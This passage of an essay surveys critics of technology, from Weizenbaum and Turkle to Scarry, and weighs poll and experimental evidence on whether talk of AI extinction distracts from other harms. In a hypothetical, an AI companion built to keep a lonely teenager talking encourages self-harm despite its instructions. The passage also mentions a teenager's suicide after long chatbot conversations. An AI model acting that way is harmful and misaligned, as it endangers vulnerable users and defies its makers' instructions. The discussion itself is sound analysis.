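Much of her evidence about how well this works comes from the companies, which have a reason to exaggerate because they sell advertising. The writer Cory Doctorow objected in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that she takes their boasts too seriously and that monopoly explains more of their power. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, calls the general mistake "criti-hype", criticism that accepts and spreads a technology's exaggerated claims about itself. The British persuasion experiments support the doubters,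 since knowing more about a person barely helped a chatbot to change their mind. But steering a player into a burger restaurant is easier than changing their vote, so the experiments may not tell us much about that kind of influence.

### Care, company and entertainment

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a program called ELIZA that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements back into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave so she could talk to it alone. Some psychiatrists suggested that a computer system could treat several hundred patients an hour.

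In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people should keep some tasks from computers even if computers could do them well. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had asked what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer, and thought the answer was nothing. Weizenbaum found the question itself obscene. A judge has lived a human life and can understand the defendant as someone else who is living one, while a computer could reach the same verdict without any such basis. He would have ruled out computers for any job that calls for respect, understanding or love. He also warned against uses with irreversible effects that nobody could fully foresee, such as speech recognition, which he expected governments to use to listen in on telephone calls.

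Weizenbaum's argument has lasted better than most claims from the 1970s about what computers can't do, because he granted that they might do the job. But an innocent defendant might well prefer a computer that made fewer mistakes than human judges. Weizenbaum would have to explain why she should accept a greater risk of prison in exchange for being understood. He was clearer about responsibility, insisting that programmers and scientists choose what to build and that talk of unstoppable progress is a way of avoiding the blame.

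Sherry Turkle taught with Weizenbaum at MIT in the 1970s. For *Alone Together* (2011) she visited nursing homes where old people were looking after Paro, a robot seal that responds to touch. One woman, who was estranged from her son, decided that the seal was sad too and tried to comfort it. To Turkle, the woman was confiding in a thing that understood nothing, while the people who could have understood her felt free to stand back.

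Turkle's argument depends on a difference between thinking and feeling. Simulated thinking may be good enough, since a calculator that only simulates arithmetic still gives the right answer, but she says simulated love is never love. The machine therefore harms the woman by deceiving her and harms her family by excusing them. Turkle places much of the responsibility on ordinary people, who are tired and busy and accept the substitute, so her remedies are domestic: meals without phones, more conversation, and a refusal to give robots the care that people owe one another. She says less about who would pay for enough human carers.

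Neil Postman, a media scholar, argued in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) that Americans were watching for the future George Orwell imagined in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* while television brought them the one Aldous Huxley imagined in *Brave New World*. Orwell's state controls people by watching and hurting them, while Huxley's people are so well entertained that nobody needs to ban books because nobody wants to read them. In 1854, an audience in Illinois listened to Stephen Douglas for three hours, went home for dinner, and came back to hear Abraham Lincoln's reply. By the time Postman wrote, the average television news story lasted 45 seconds. He had nobody to accuse, since viewers were enjoying themselves, and he could propose little except teaching children how television shapes what they think, which he admitted was a desperate hope.

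His contrast helps sort the harms of AI. A swarm of invented people that drives a journalist out of public life would fit Orwell's novel, while a chatbot that takes your side in every quarrel would fit Huxley's. Extinction stories are usually closer to Orwell's, because something hostile acts against people's will. People who watch only for that kind of threat could overlook the harm done by machines they like.

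Jaron Lanier, the computer scientist who coined the term "virtual reality", told the Guardian in a March 2023 interview excerpted by REDEF that he feared people would use technology to become "mutually unintelligible" or insane, and would die because they no longer understood enough to survive. He did not fear that "a new alien entity" would take over and destroy them. He described part of how this could happen to The Creative Process, saying that when a computer passes Alan Turing's test by seeming human in conversation, it may be only because the human has become more like a computer. Lanier thinks this happens on social media, where people let algorithms guide them.

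Jaron Lanier wants companies to pay the people whose work AI learns from, an idea he calls "data dignity". According to TechCentral.ie, people would then stop treating AI as a deity and see the workforce inside it. Lanier still talks about extinction, though. Landymore, in *Insanity Nexus*, quotes him saying that cheap and fast fake news "is where we might see our extinction", and his website lists an earlier Guardian interview headlined "Extinction is on the table". He disagrees with Hubinger mostly about how extinction would happen. He also offers no way to tell whether people are getting harder to understand or only arguing in public more often.

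### Extinction and the limits of feeling

Günther Anders, a German philosopher, spent much of his life writing about the atom bomb. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (roughly, "The Obsolescence of Human Beings", 1956), he described a gap between what people can make and what they can imagine or feel. A bomber crew can kill 100,000 people in a morning, but nobody can picture that many deaths, let alone mourn them. The gap also explains how decent people could build such a weapon, since most of them did one small job competently and never had to think about the rest.

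Anders later wrote to Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had reported clear weather over Hiroshima before the bombing and later suffered guilt and repeated breakdowns. Anders thought Eatherly's distress was the healthy reaction, and found other people's calm more disturbing. He wanted people to exercise their moral imagination until it caught up with their machines, though he never really explained how. His work counts against the idea that extinction talk must push empathy out of view, since he talked about extinction constantly and attributed the threat to people's inability to feel enough.

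Jonathan Schell, an American journalist, argued in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) that extinction is worse than a very large number of deaths because it also prevents everyone who might have lived later from being born, a loss he called the second death. He admitted that scientists could not say whether a nuclear war would kill everybody. But because extinction cannot be undone, he concluded that people should treat the possibility as if it were a certainty. Richards and colleagues compare very similar reasoning to Pascal's wager. Schell wanted countries to give up both nuclear weapons and the sovereignty that lets them go to war, and left it to others to work out how. He also believed that the threat was already doing harm, because marriage, art and politics all assume that there will be future generations.

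The philosopher Hans Jonas turned a similar thought into a rule. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), he argued that when experts disagree about a technology with enormous consequences, people should give more weight to the worse forecast. They lose some time and some benefits if they heed a gloomy forecast that turns out to be wrong, but they may lose everything if they rely on a mistaken cheerful one.

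Jonas's rule is less helpful when disaster is forecast for both choices. Suppose a government must decide whether to license an AI system that designs vaccines. One adviser warns that terrorists will use it to make a virus, and another that millions will die in the next natural pandemic without it. The rule settles this only if just one of the disasters is permanent. Extinction is permanent, so the rule suits it better than most problems, but someone still has to show that the forecast is credible enough to count.

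Jonas asked people to act so that "genuine human life" could continue, and he would not have been satisfied with a population that was fed and safe but incapable of moral choice. Yet he also thought an authoritarian government might be better than a democracy at imposing the sacrifices he expected to be necessary.

### Weapons that take away the citizen's say

In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, argues that weapons able to end humanity damage democracy even if nobody ever fires them. She thinks nobody can keep both such weapons and democracy. She explained the argument in Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014).

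On her account, people form a society largely to stop themselves from injuring one another, so they should make it hard to start a war. The American Constitution provides two checks. Congress has to declare war, and then a great many citizens have to agree to fight it. The second is a real check because soldiers do refuse. About 250,000 deserted from the Southern side in the American Civil War. After the First World War, Winston Churchill wanted to send troops against the Bolsheviks in Russia, but complained to the prime minister that the soldiers wouldn't let him.

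Scarry calls nuclear missiles "out-of-ratio" weapons because they let a very small number of people kill a very large number. They remove two checks on a president, because launching them does not require an army that might refuse, and an incoming attack leaves no time for Congress to vote. During the impeachment proceedings of 1974, Richard Nixon told reporters that he could pick up the telephone in his office and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. Scarry says the country could have got rid of the weapons, but instead "we got rid of Congress and the citizens."

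Scarry believes the damage then spreads, much as Winner feared. Congress has not formally declared war since the invention of the atom bomb, and she thinks losing its gravest duty weakened it in everything else. Secrecy also keeps voters from judging presidents for what they nearly did. She counts nine occasions on which presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon considered using nuclear weapons or came close to it. The public knew about only one at the time, the Cuban missile crisis, and learned of the others 30 or 40 years later.

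Scarry's argument also concerns empathy. In a 2018 conversation that Ablow published as *An Interview with Elaine Scarry* (2019), she said that after seventy years Americans had come to feel worthless at defending their country or helping one another in a disaster. She contrasted them with the Swiss, whose law requires a fallout shelter for every house. The American government built elaborate shelters for the president and told everybody else that shelters were ridiculous.

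Scarry borrows a distinction from public health between narrative compassion, which people feel for one, two or three individuals, and statistical compassion, which they would need to feel for thousands or millions. People are fairly good at the first but terrible at the second, and the first can interfere with the second. For the seventieth anniversary of the Nagasaki bombing, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists ran a suspenseful article about the crew that dropped the bomb. The fuel pump failed, the planes missed their rendezvous and the bomb began to arm itself in mid-air. Readers would naturally hope that the crew survived, even though tens of thousands of people in Nagasaki would not have burned to death that day if the plane had gone down over the Pacific.

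She notices something similar about the mushroom cloud. People call it awesome, but they can see it only from far away, and survivors in Hiroshima and Nagasaki say they saw no cloud. The scale of the suffering makes the people who caused it seem magnificent. Ball's suspicion that warnings about AI double as marketing is a commercial version of the same complaint, since a company that might kill everyone sounds very powerful.

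Scarry wants the nuclear states to dismantle their weapons together. In the meantime, she wants presidents to report every year how often they considered using them. She also wants the military draft restored, and she wants any president who goes to war without a declaration from Congress to be impeached. According to Ablow, a bill to require such a declaration before any nuclear first strike had 55 sponsors in the House of Representatives and 13 in the Senate by May 2019. Scarry herself thought it seemed utopian.

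Reviewers admired Scarry's book but were less convinced by its argument. *Bomb Control*, a 2015 review in Issues in Science and Technology, called the choice between constitution and arsenal too simple, since governments had already cut the world's warheads from more than 60,000 to about 10,000. Taking land-based missiles off high alert would also give a president hours or days to consult Congress, which weakens the argument that there is no time to do so, although one person could still give the order. The New York Times review, reprinted in Business Standard as *Absolute power*, complained that Scarry never explains why nobody has used the weapons since 1945, or why Americans tolerate the arrangement.

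The history is also more complicated than Scarry suggests. Presidents fought in Korea and Vietnam without a declaration of war and without using nuclear weapons, so Congress may have lost its power over war for other reasons. The United States also passed the Voting Rights Act, which secured the vote for millions of Black citizens, in 1965, when its nuclear stockpile was near its peak, so a country can become more democratic while keeping these weapons. Scarry has a stronger case for a narrower claim, that American citizens have almost no say in whether to kill millions of people in an afternoon.

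The narrower claim carries over to AI quite easily. If a few executives think their product has a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody and keep building it, they have made a decision for eight billion people who never authorised it. Those people have a complaint even if the catastrophe never happens. Coxon's phrase about "gambling with our lives" is partly about consent, so a warning of extinction can contain a democratic argument, provided that someone asks who gave permission. The comparison with missiles fails in one important respect, because a missile is good only for threatening and killing, whereas the same AI model can run a weapon and help with homework. People who use a thing every day will be slower to demand its abolition, an effect that fits Mumford's idea of technology as a bribe.

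### The Pope's encyclical

On 15 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV signed an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence" (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII had responded to the factory age by defending fair wages and workers' associations. Soon after his election in 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because AI raised new questions about dignity, justice and work.

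In Catholic teaching, a person has a dignity that doesn't depend on being useful or clever, and lives in relation to other people. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note from January 2025, applied this teaching to AI. It argued that AI can simulate empathy but not have it, so nobody should pass off a chatbot as a person, and that children who grow up with chatbots may learn to treat relationships as transactions. It also warned that autonomous weapons might threaten humanity's survival.

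A critic who starts from the dignity of each person can therefore object to a lost job, a false friend and a war between machines for the same reason, without proving that one leads to another. This approach is less helpful when a government can afford to address only one of these harms. Readers who do not believe that every person is made in the image of God also need another basis for human dignity, though many have one.

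| Critic | What is harmed | How | Who is responsible | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mumford | Self-government and personal autonomy | Large systems replace disobedient people and share out goods | Nobody in particular; the managers are trapped too | Cut systems back to a human scale |
| Winner | The balance of power in a community | Designs favour some groups; some machines need strict control | Whoever makes the early decisions | Debate technologies as carefully as laws, before building them |
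| Zuboff | The ability to decide one's own future | Companies predict behaviour and steer it | Technology companies and permissive governments | Ban the trade in predictions |
| Weizenbaum | Judgement and respect between people | People hand human tasks to computers | Scientists and programmers | Keep some tasks from computers |
| Turkle | Real care and conversation | People settle for simulations | Designers, but also families and institutions | Talk more; refuse the substitute |
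| Postman | Serious public debate | Entertainment takes over politics | Almost everybody | Teach children about media |
| Lanier | Sanity and mutual understanding | Algorithms guide people and spread falsehoods | An industry that treats AI as a deity | Pay people for their data |
| Anders | Humanity, through its failure to feel | People make more than they can imagine | Everyone who does a small part of the work | Exercise the moral imagination |
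| Schell | The living and everyone not yet born | Nuclear war | Sovereign states and the citizens who accept their arsenals | Abolish the weapons and reinvent politics |
| Jonas | The future of genuine human life | People gamble on hopeful forecasts | Anyone with the power to act | Give more weight to the worse forecast |
| Scarry | Citizens' consent, and their care for one another | A few people can kill millions without help | Presidents, Congress and, increasingly, a silent public | Restore Congress's role; dismantle the weapons |

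### A lonely teenager's AI companion

A fifteen-year-old girl with no friends at her new school might talk to an AI companion for two hours every night. The companion remembers her day, never loses patience and tells her it misses her.

Turkle would notice that the companion doesn't miss the girl. In *Alone Together*, a boy of the same age says he would rather get advice about school from a robot than from his father, because the robot would have a bigger database. Turkle would worry that the girl is learning to expect friends without needs, and that her parents have stopped asking why she is always in her room. But the girl may be telling the companion things she would otherwise tell nobody, and Turkle's standard of real friendship doesn't help her much when no real friend is available.

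Zuboff would be more interested in the company. When a teenager confides in its companion for two hours a night, the company gets an excellent record of what upsets her and what keeps her talking, which it could use to sell her things or to keep her from leaving. Zuboff could explain why the companion says it misses the girl just as she is about to log off. Zuboff would have less to say about a charity that offered the same companion for free and collected no data, though the girl might still spend every evening with it.

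Winner would go back to the decisions people made before the girl downloaded her companion. Somebody chose to sell companions to fifteen-year-olds, and somebody decided that this one would talk for as long as she liked rather than say goodnight after half an hour and suggest the school drama club. Such choices become much harder to reopen once millions of teenagers have the habit and investors have their money in it. But Winner's method is about how a technology distributes power, so the girl's mother couldn't use it to tell whether her daughter is better or worse off than she was in September.

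Someone who thinks mainly about extinction would ask whether the company can control what it has made. If its engineers instructed the companion never to encourage self-harm and it did so anyway, that would be a small case of misalignment, and an alignment researcher could do more about it than Turkle, Zuboff or Winner. But if the companion does exactly what its makers intended, this person would notice no problem, because the girl and everyone else are still alive. On Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, her isolation could count as a tiny loss of society's resilience, but that is a strange reason to care that she is lonely.

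### Where these critics go wrong

Critics of technology often mistake change for loss. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will weaken people's memories. The king may have been right about memory, but we know of his warning because Plato wrote it down. Mumford praised the pottery of fifth-century Athens as work that no slave-driver's whip had marked, though some of the potters were probably slaves. The audience that listened to Lincoln after dinner lived in a country where women could not vote and millions of people were enslaved. Something may still have been lost, but these examples show why a critic should compare the present with the past as it was, including the people who had no part in public debate.

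Some of the claims are also very hard to test. Mumford allowed that the system might keep elections as a "playful device", so their survival need not count against his claim, and it is hard to think what would. Even Winner's most famous example has turned out to be doubtful. He reported that Robert Moses, who built New York's parkways, made the bridges over them too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black people away from a public beach. In 1999 the sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out that the rules already kept buses off those parkways and that other roads led to the beach. The tomato harvester is better evidence, because Winner could count the farms. Researchers could test Turkle's worry only after turning it into something they could measure, such as hours spent with other people, and the effects they have found so far are small.

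Blaszczyk (2025), in *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy*, shares the critics' concerns but points out that anybody can use their language, including the word "human". In January 2025 the Trump administration combined deregulation with an AI policy that aimed at "human flourishing". OpenAI asked for permissive copyright rules in the name of "democratic AI", while the Motion Picture Association asked for stricter ones in the name of "human creativity". Copyright offices say that human authors are at the centre of the law, but publishers and other intermediaries usually get the money. Many laws require a human to oversee an AI system's decisions, but that person may just approve decisions they cannot evaluate.

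The same objection applies to talk of saving humanity, which the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed in 2023 without having to do anything else that day. Blaszczyk still wants people to speak up for human beings, but he also wants them to look at what a proposal would do in practice, which is often easy to find out. For example, a company that sells AI companions to teenagers can sincerely promise "human connection", but its customers could ask whether it has ever shortened the conversations of a girl who was talking to its companion for two hours a night.

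## Does hearing about extinction make people worry less about other harms?

Many critics of the extinction framing claim that attention to extinction reduces attention to AI's other harms. This claim is called the distraction hypothesis. For example, a mother who hears on the news that AI may kill everyone by 2030 might worry less about her daughter's evenings with an AI companion, because they seem trivial by comparison. But she might worry more, because the people giving the warning belong to the industry that made the companion. Experiments and opinion polls can test the hypothesis for ordinary people, but not for newsrooms or governments, which might drop a subject even if the public still cared about it.

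### The finite pool of worry

The psychology behind the hypothesis is older than the debate about AI. In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer argued that people have limited emotional resources for coping with bad events, and that these resources take time to recover. In 2006 Elke Weber, who studies how people judge risks, applied a similar idea to climate change. She argued that people have a finite pool of worry, so they become less afraid of other hazards as they become more afraid of one. She cited farmers on the Argentine Pampas who had grown more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political risks had not shrunk.

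The Covid pandemic was a good test because it gave almost everybody a large new worry at the same time. If people have a finite pool of worry, they should have become less worried about climate change. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed British people about the climate in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021) reported that people still thought climate change was real and serious, much as they had before.

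Matthew Sisco and colleagues, including Weber, distinguished worry from attention in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (2023). People paid less attention to climate change as the pandemic took over, but they did not worry about it less, and worry about one danger tended to go with worry about the other. Similarly, someone with a leaking roof whose car breaks down will probably spend the week on the car while still worrying just as much about the roof.

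Covid and climate change are also separate subjects, whereas extinction and deepfakes are both dangers of AI, often from the same companies. Someone who learns that a company may be unable to control its models has a new reason to distrust its chatbots. So a warning about extinction might increase worry about AI's other harms, even if worrying about one subject did reduce worry about unrelated ones.

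### Five headlines, three experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction hypothesis directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part twice.

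One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a line or two of introduction. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

In the first experiment, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. The researchers later thought this question mixed too many things. For example, someone might believe that AI could flood an election with fake news, but that it probably won't, or that it wouldn't matter much if it did. The second experiment therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third asked about capability, likelihood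 and impact.

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across their three experiments, recording them before they collected the data so that they could not choose convenient ones afterwards. If all 69 had been false, tests with the usual 5% threshold would still have appeared to confirm three or four of them by chance. They therefore also reported P values adjusted for the number of tests. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, so a low one is evidence of an effect.

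| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines, in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
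| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of ending humanity, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms also rose, although only one rise was clearly more than chance. Those ratings should have fallen if worrying about extinction made people worry less about immediate harms.

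The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second experiment. Its P value was below 0.005 before the adjustment and 0.051 afterwards, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Such a narrow miss is not enough reason to dismiss the result. One plausible explanation is that a biased hiring program may seem less important to someone who has just read about human extinction, even if they think the program is just as biased.

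The third experiment is the better reason to doubt the fall found in the second. It had more participants and found a rise of 0.11 points. The unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way. There could therefore still be a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but a fall of 0.42 is unlikely. The two experiments were not identical, since half of the participants in the second were British, and each participant in it rated only one statement about immediate harms, while those in the third rated all of the statements. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. Their title makes the slightly stronger claim that extinction narratives "do not distract".

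Participants were also more worried about immediate harms than about extinction to begin with. In the third experiment, they thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and that these harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read.

Oddly, respondents thought on average that existential harms would have about as much impact as immediate ones if they happened. Taken literally, this would make the end of humanity about as significant as biased software or misinformation. Perhaps people rated anything that sounded bad so highly that they had no room left on the scale for extinction, or perhaps many of them weren't picturing everyone dying. Either way, these ratings are only a rough guide to which danger someone would put first.

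### What the headlines could not test

Participants read five headlines once and answered questions straight away. Someone who followed the news in September 2026 heard about extinction for weeks, from a resigning researcher, a Nobel laureate and many television presenters. The effects of repeated exposure could build up, or people could get used to it. By 2024, many people in the control group must have already come across the 2023 statement on extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of additional exposure.

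A survey also removes the competition for attention. The researchers asked every participant about immediate harms, so nobody could forget about them. Outside a survey, a person with time for only one article about AI might read about extinction instead of surveillance. The Covid research suggests that displacement is most likely when attention is limited in this way. Rating scales can't detect it, because a participant can give every harm a high rating.

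A better test would make people choose, for example by picking three articles from a list of twenty or dividing $100 between charities. Someone might rate extinction and misinformation at eight out of ten each and then give the whole $100 to a group that works on extinction. Hoes and Gilardi included some harder choices in their earlier experiments, such as ranking risks and signing a petition, but they base their article's conclusion on the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

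The article also covers only part of what critics say extinction talk hides, which is worry about democracy and about human empathy. It names bias, misinformation, job losses and deepfake pornography as immediate harms. Misinformation is part of the worry about democracy, but seizures of power and institutions that stop using their judgement are different problems. None of the named harms concerns friendship or empathy. A warning about extinction might leave people just as worried about fake news and still make a teenager's AI companion seem unimportant.

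And people can worry only about harms that occur to them. An experiment on storytelling looked at the harms people could think of themselves, and found that discussing stories about AI widened the range. It measured the range with entropy, a number that is low when most answers are of the same kind and high when they spread evenly over many kinds. If everybody names job losses, the entropy is 0. If the answers divide evenly between two kinds of harm it is 1, and with four kinds it is 2. (The formula multiplies the share of answers in each category by the base-2 logarithm of that share, adds up the results and reverses the sign.)

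In the storytelling experiment, entropy was 2.33 without the discussion of stories, equivalent to an even spread over about five kinds of harm, and 3.70 with it, equivalent to about thirteen. Entropy doesn't measure how worried participants were or whether the extra harms were realistic, but the result suggests that what people have just been talking about affects which dangers they think of. If extinction headlines narrowed the range of dangers people think of, participants' ratings of a ready-made list would not have shown it.

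### The autumn of 2026

Coxon's resignation on 8 September exposed the public to far more talk of extinction than any experiment could, and pollsters soon asked Americans about the risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Tangermann's *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (2026) reports that in a Politico poll earlier that month, about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance of advanced AI destroying humanity.

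In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey from February and March, 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June in which 27% thought that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first survey asked about concern over technology in general and the second asked how likely extinction from AI was.

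| Source | Date in 2026 | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | February to March | They were very or somewhat concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| Jain | May to June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, in Tangermann | September | There is at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds |
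| Quinnipiac University Poll | September | They were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The questions are too different for the huge gap between the results to show a rise. It is much easier to be somewhat concerned that AI could threaten survival than to call extinction likely. Someone who puts the chance at 10%, as Hubinger does, could give the worried answer to Quinnipiac and the calm answer in Jain's poll without changing their mind. Fear of extinction may well have jumped in September, but pollsters would need to have asked the same question before and after to show it.

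YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers to a repeated poll question. The share of liberals who were concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly moved, from 45% to 44%. The change among liberals took place over three years, which is too long to credit it to one researcher's resignation.

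In September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac they expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. If talk of extinction had reduced other worries, this figure might have fallen. But the question covers all of AI's possible effects on daily life, so people could have become less worried about fake videos and more worried about their jobs without changing the figure.

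Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least a quarter of Americans must have had that concern and also worried more about human misuse of AI than about autonomous agents. So even three weeks after the warning, when the subject was widely covered in the news, fear of extinction had not made most people forget about human misuse.

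But nobody knows how people would have answered in August. If 65% would have chosen people then, the warning did shift attention towards machines. And "people using AI to do harm" could mean a terrorist with a virus or a politician with a deepfake, so those who chose that answer weren't necessarily worried about democracy.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published ten days after Coxon resigned, reported a similar pattern. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. By October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). People can want AI to slow down for any of the reasons in this debate, or for several at once.

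### Fear for democracy came first

The best evidence about the worry over democracy predates September. Every year Chapman University in California asks Americans what they are afraid of. In the 2026 survey, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, and 49.7% that it would hurt the economy, according to Madata.GR's Greek news report *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στους δέκα μεγαλύτερους φόβους των Αμερικανών για πρώτη φορά* (2026). These were the third and seventh most common fears, and no fear of AI had reached the top ten before. The university collected the answers in the spring, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026), but published the results in October, and several news outlets presented them as part of the autumn's alarm.

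After more than three years of warnings about extinction from famous people, half of Americans were afraid of what AI might do to politics. If those warnings distracted people from the risks to democracy, the effect was small.

There are two reasons not to make too much of the ranking. Chapman added new questions about AI in 2026, and a fear can't enter the top ten unless the survey asks about it. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) shows that 49.2% were already afraid of AI replacing people at work. The ranking also counts how many people are afraid of something, not how afraid they are, so it doesn't support Tangermann's headline that Americans were more scared of AI than of a loved one getting cancer. The typical American would probably be more frightened by a parent's cancer diagnosis than by election deepfakes. Ashley Wendell Kranjac, a sociologist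 who works on the survey, warned that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story".

People who use AI seem to fear it less. Among those who used it at least once a week, 46% were afraid of what it might do to politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. This may be because using AI reassures people, or because people who are afraid of it avoid it.

YouGov's survey of February and March asked about many worries in the same way, so the answers can be compared, though it covered technology in general, not just AI. About twice as many people were *very* concerned about social relationships as about extinction, and about three times as many were very concerned about elections.

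| Possible effect of technology | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 63% | 84% |
| Political polarization | 46% | 74% |
| Elections | 43% | 72% |
| Social relationships | 27% | 61% |
| The end of the human race | 14% | 41% |

YouGov found that Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about technology ending humanity (46% against 37%), and also about its effects on the environment (75% against 39%), economic inequality (70% against 44%) and discrimination (70% against 44%). If people had a fixed amount of worry, Democrats' greater concern about extinction should have left them less for these other harms. Republicans were more concerned about moral values, so Democrats did not worry more about everything.

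This fits the Covid research, in which worries tended to go together, but it compares different people. An anxious woman may worry about both extinction and elections, while her calm brother worries about neither. That doesn't show how the woman's worry about elections would change if she became more frightened of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are better evidence because the people who read about extinction were chosen at random.

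### Do people care about the effect on relationships?

Many people also worry that AI will harm relationships, although critics of extinction talk rarely mention this. In June 2025, Pew Research Center found that half of Americans expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, while only 5% expected it to make them better. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), an Elon University survey, found in May 2026 that 69% thought AI would weaken the bonds between people, including 33% who thought it would do so a lot. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) found in June 2026 that 72% agreed AI threatened human connection. Fear of AI harming personal relationships was also among the 25 most common fears in Chapman's survey.

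These numbers are higher than the evidence on empathy justifies, since experiments so far have found mostly small effects. Some may be high because people easily agree with gloomy statements. Rainie and Anderson also found that most people felt positive about their own use of AI, and some said it had given them better advice than family or friends might have, so people may be worried about what AI does to others.

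All these surveys took place before September 2026, so they can't show whether Coxon's warning made people forget about relationships. They do count against a stronger version of the distraction hypothesis, in which years of extinction talk had already hidden the problem. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, a period that included the spread of ChatGPT and the statement on extinction. It then stayed between 50% and 52% until June 2026. Concern about AI in daily life therefore grew while extinction became a public subject, though it might have grown faster if the warnings had been about something else.

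### Worry that leads nowhere

In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Most of those who thought extinction was likely, 25% of all voters, did not name AI. That leaves about 2% of voters who did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction was likely, which is only slightly higher than the 6% among voters in general.

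Voters who say extinction is likely but care more about the price of groceries may be less inconsistent than they seem. They may mean that it is likely in 300 years, or they may name the issues they think a politician could do something about. Some may also say that extinction is likely without believing it firmly enough to act on it.

This means defenders of the extinction framing can't count 27% of voters as supporters, and critics have to explain how a belief that so rarely changes anyone's priorities could crowd out other concerns. The poll took place in early summer, and the warning in September may have moved AI up the list. Even so, AI as a whole would take one place on a list of two issues, so a voter who adds it out of fear of extinction is more likely to drop immigration or health care than deepfakes.

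In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about several dangers of AI on 1,063 people to find out which could move them to act. Messages about jobs and children did best, and extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group. In their separate survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

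They suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how quickly something can grow when it keeps doubling, and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They contrast this with the case of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. People can imagine losing a child more easily than being taken apart by a swarm of tiny machines. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through years of warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025 when the press reported stories like Raine's.

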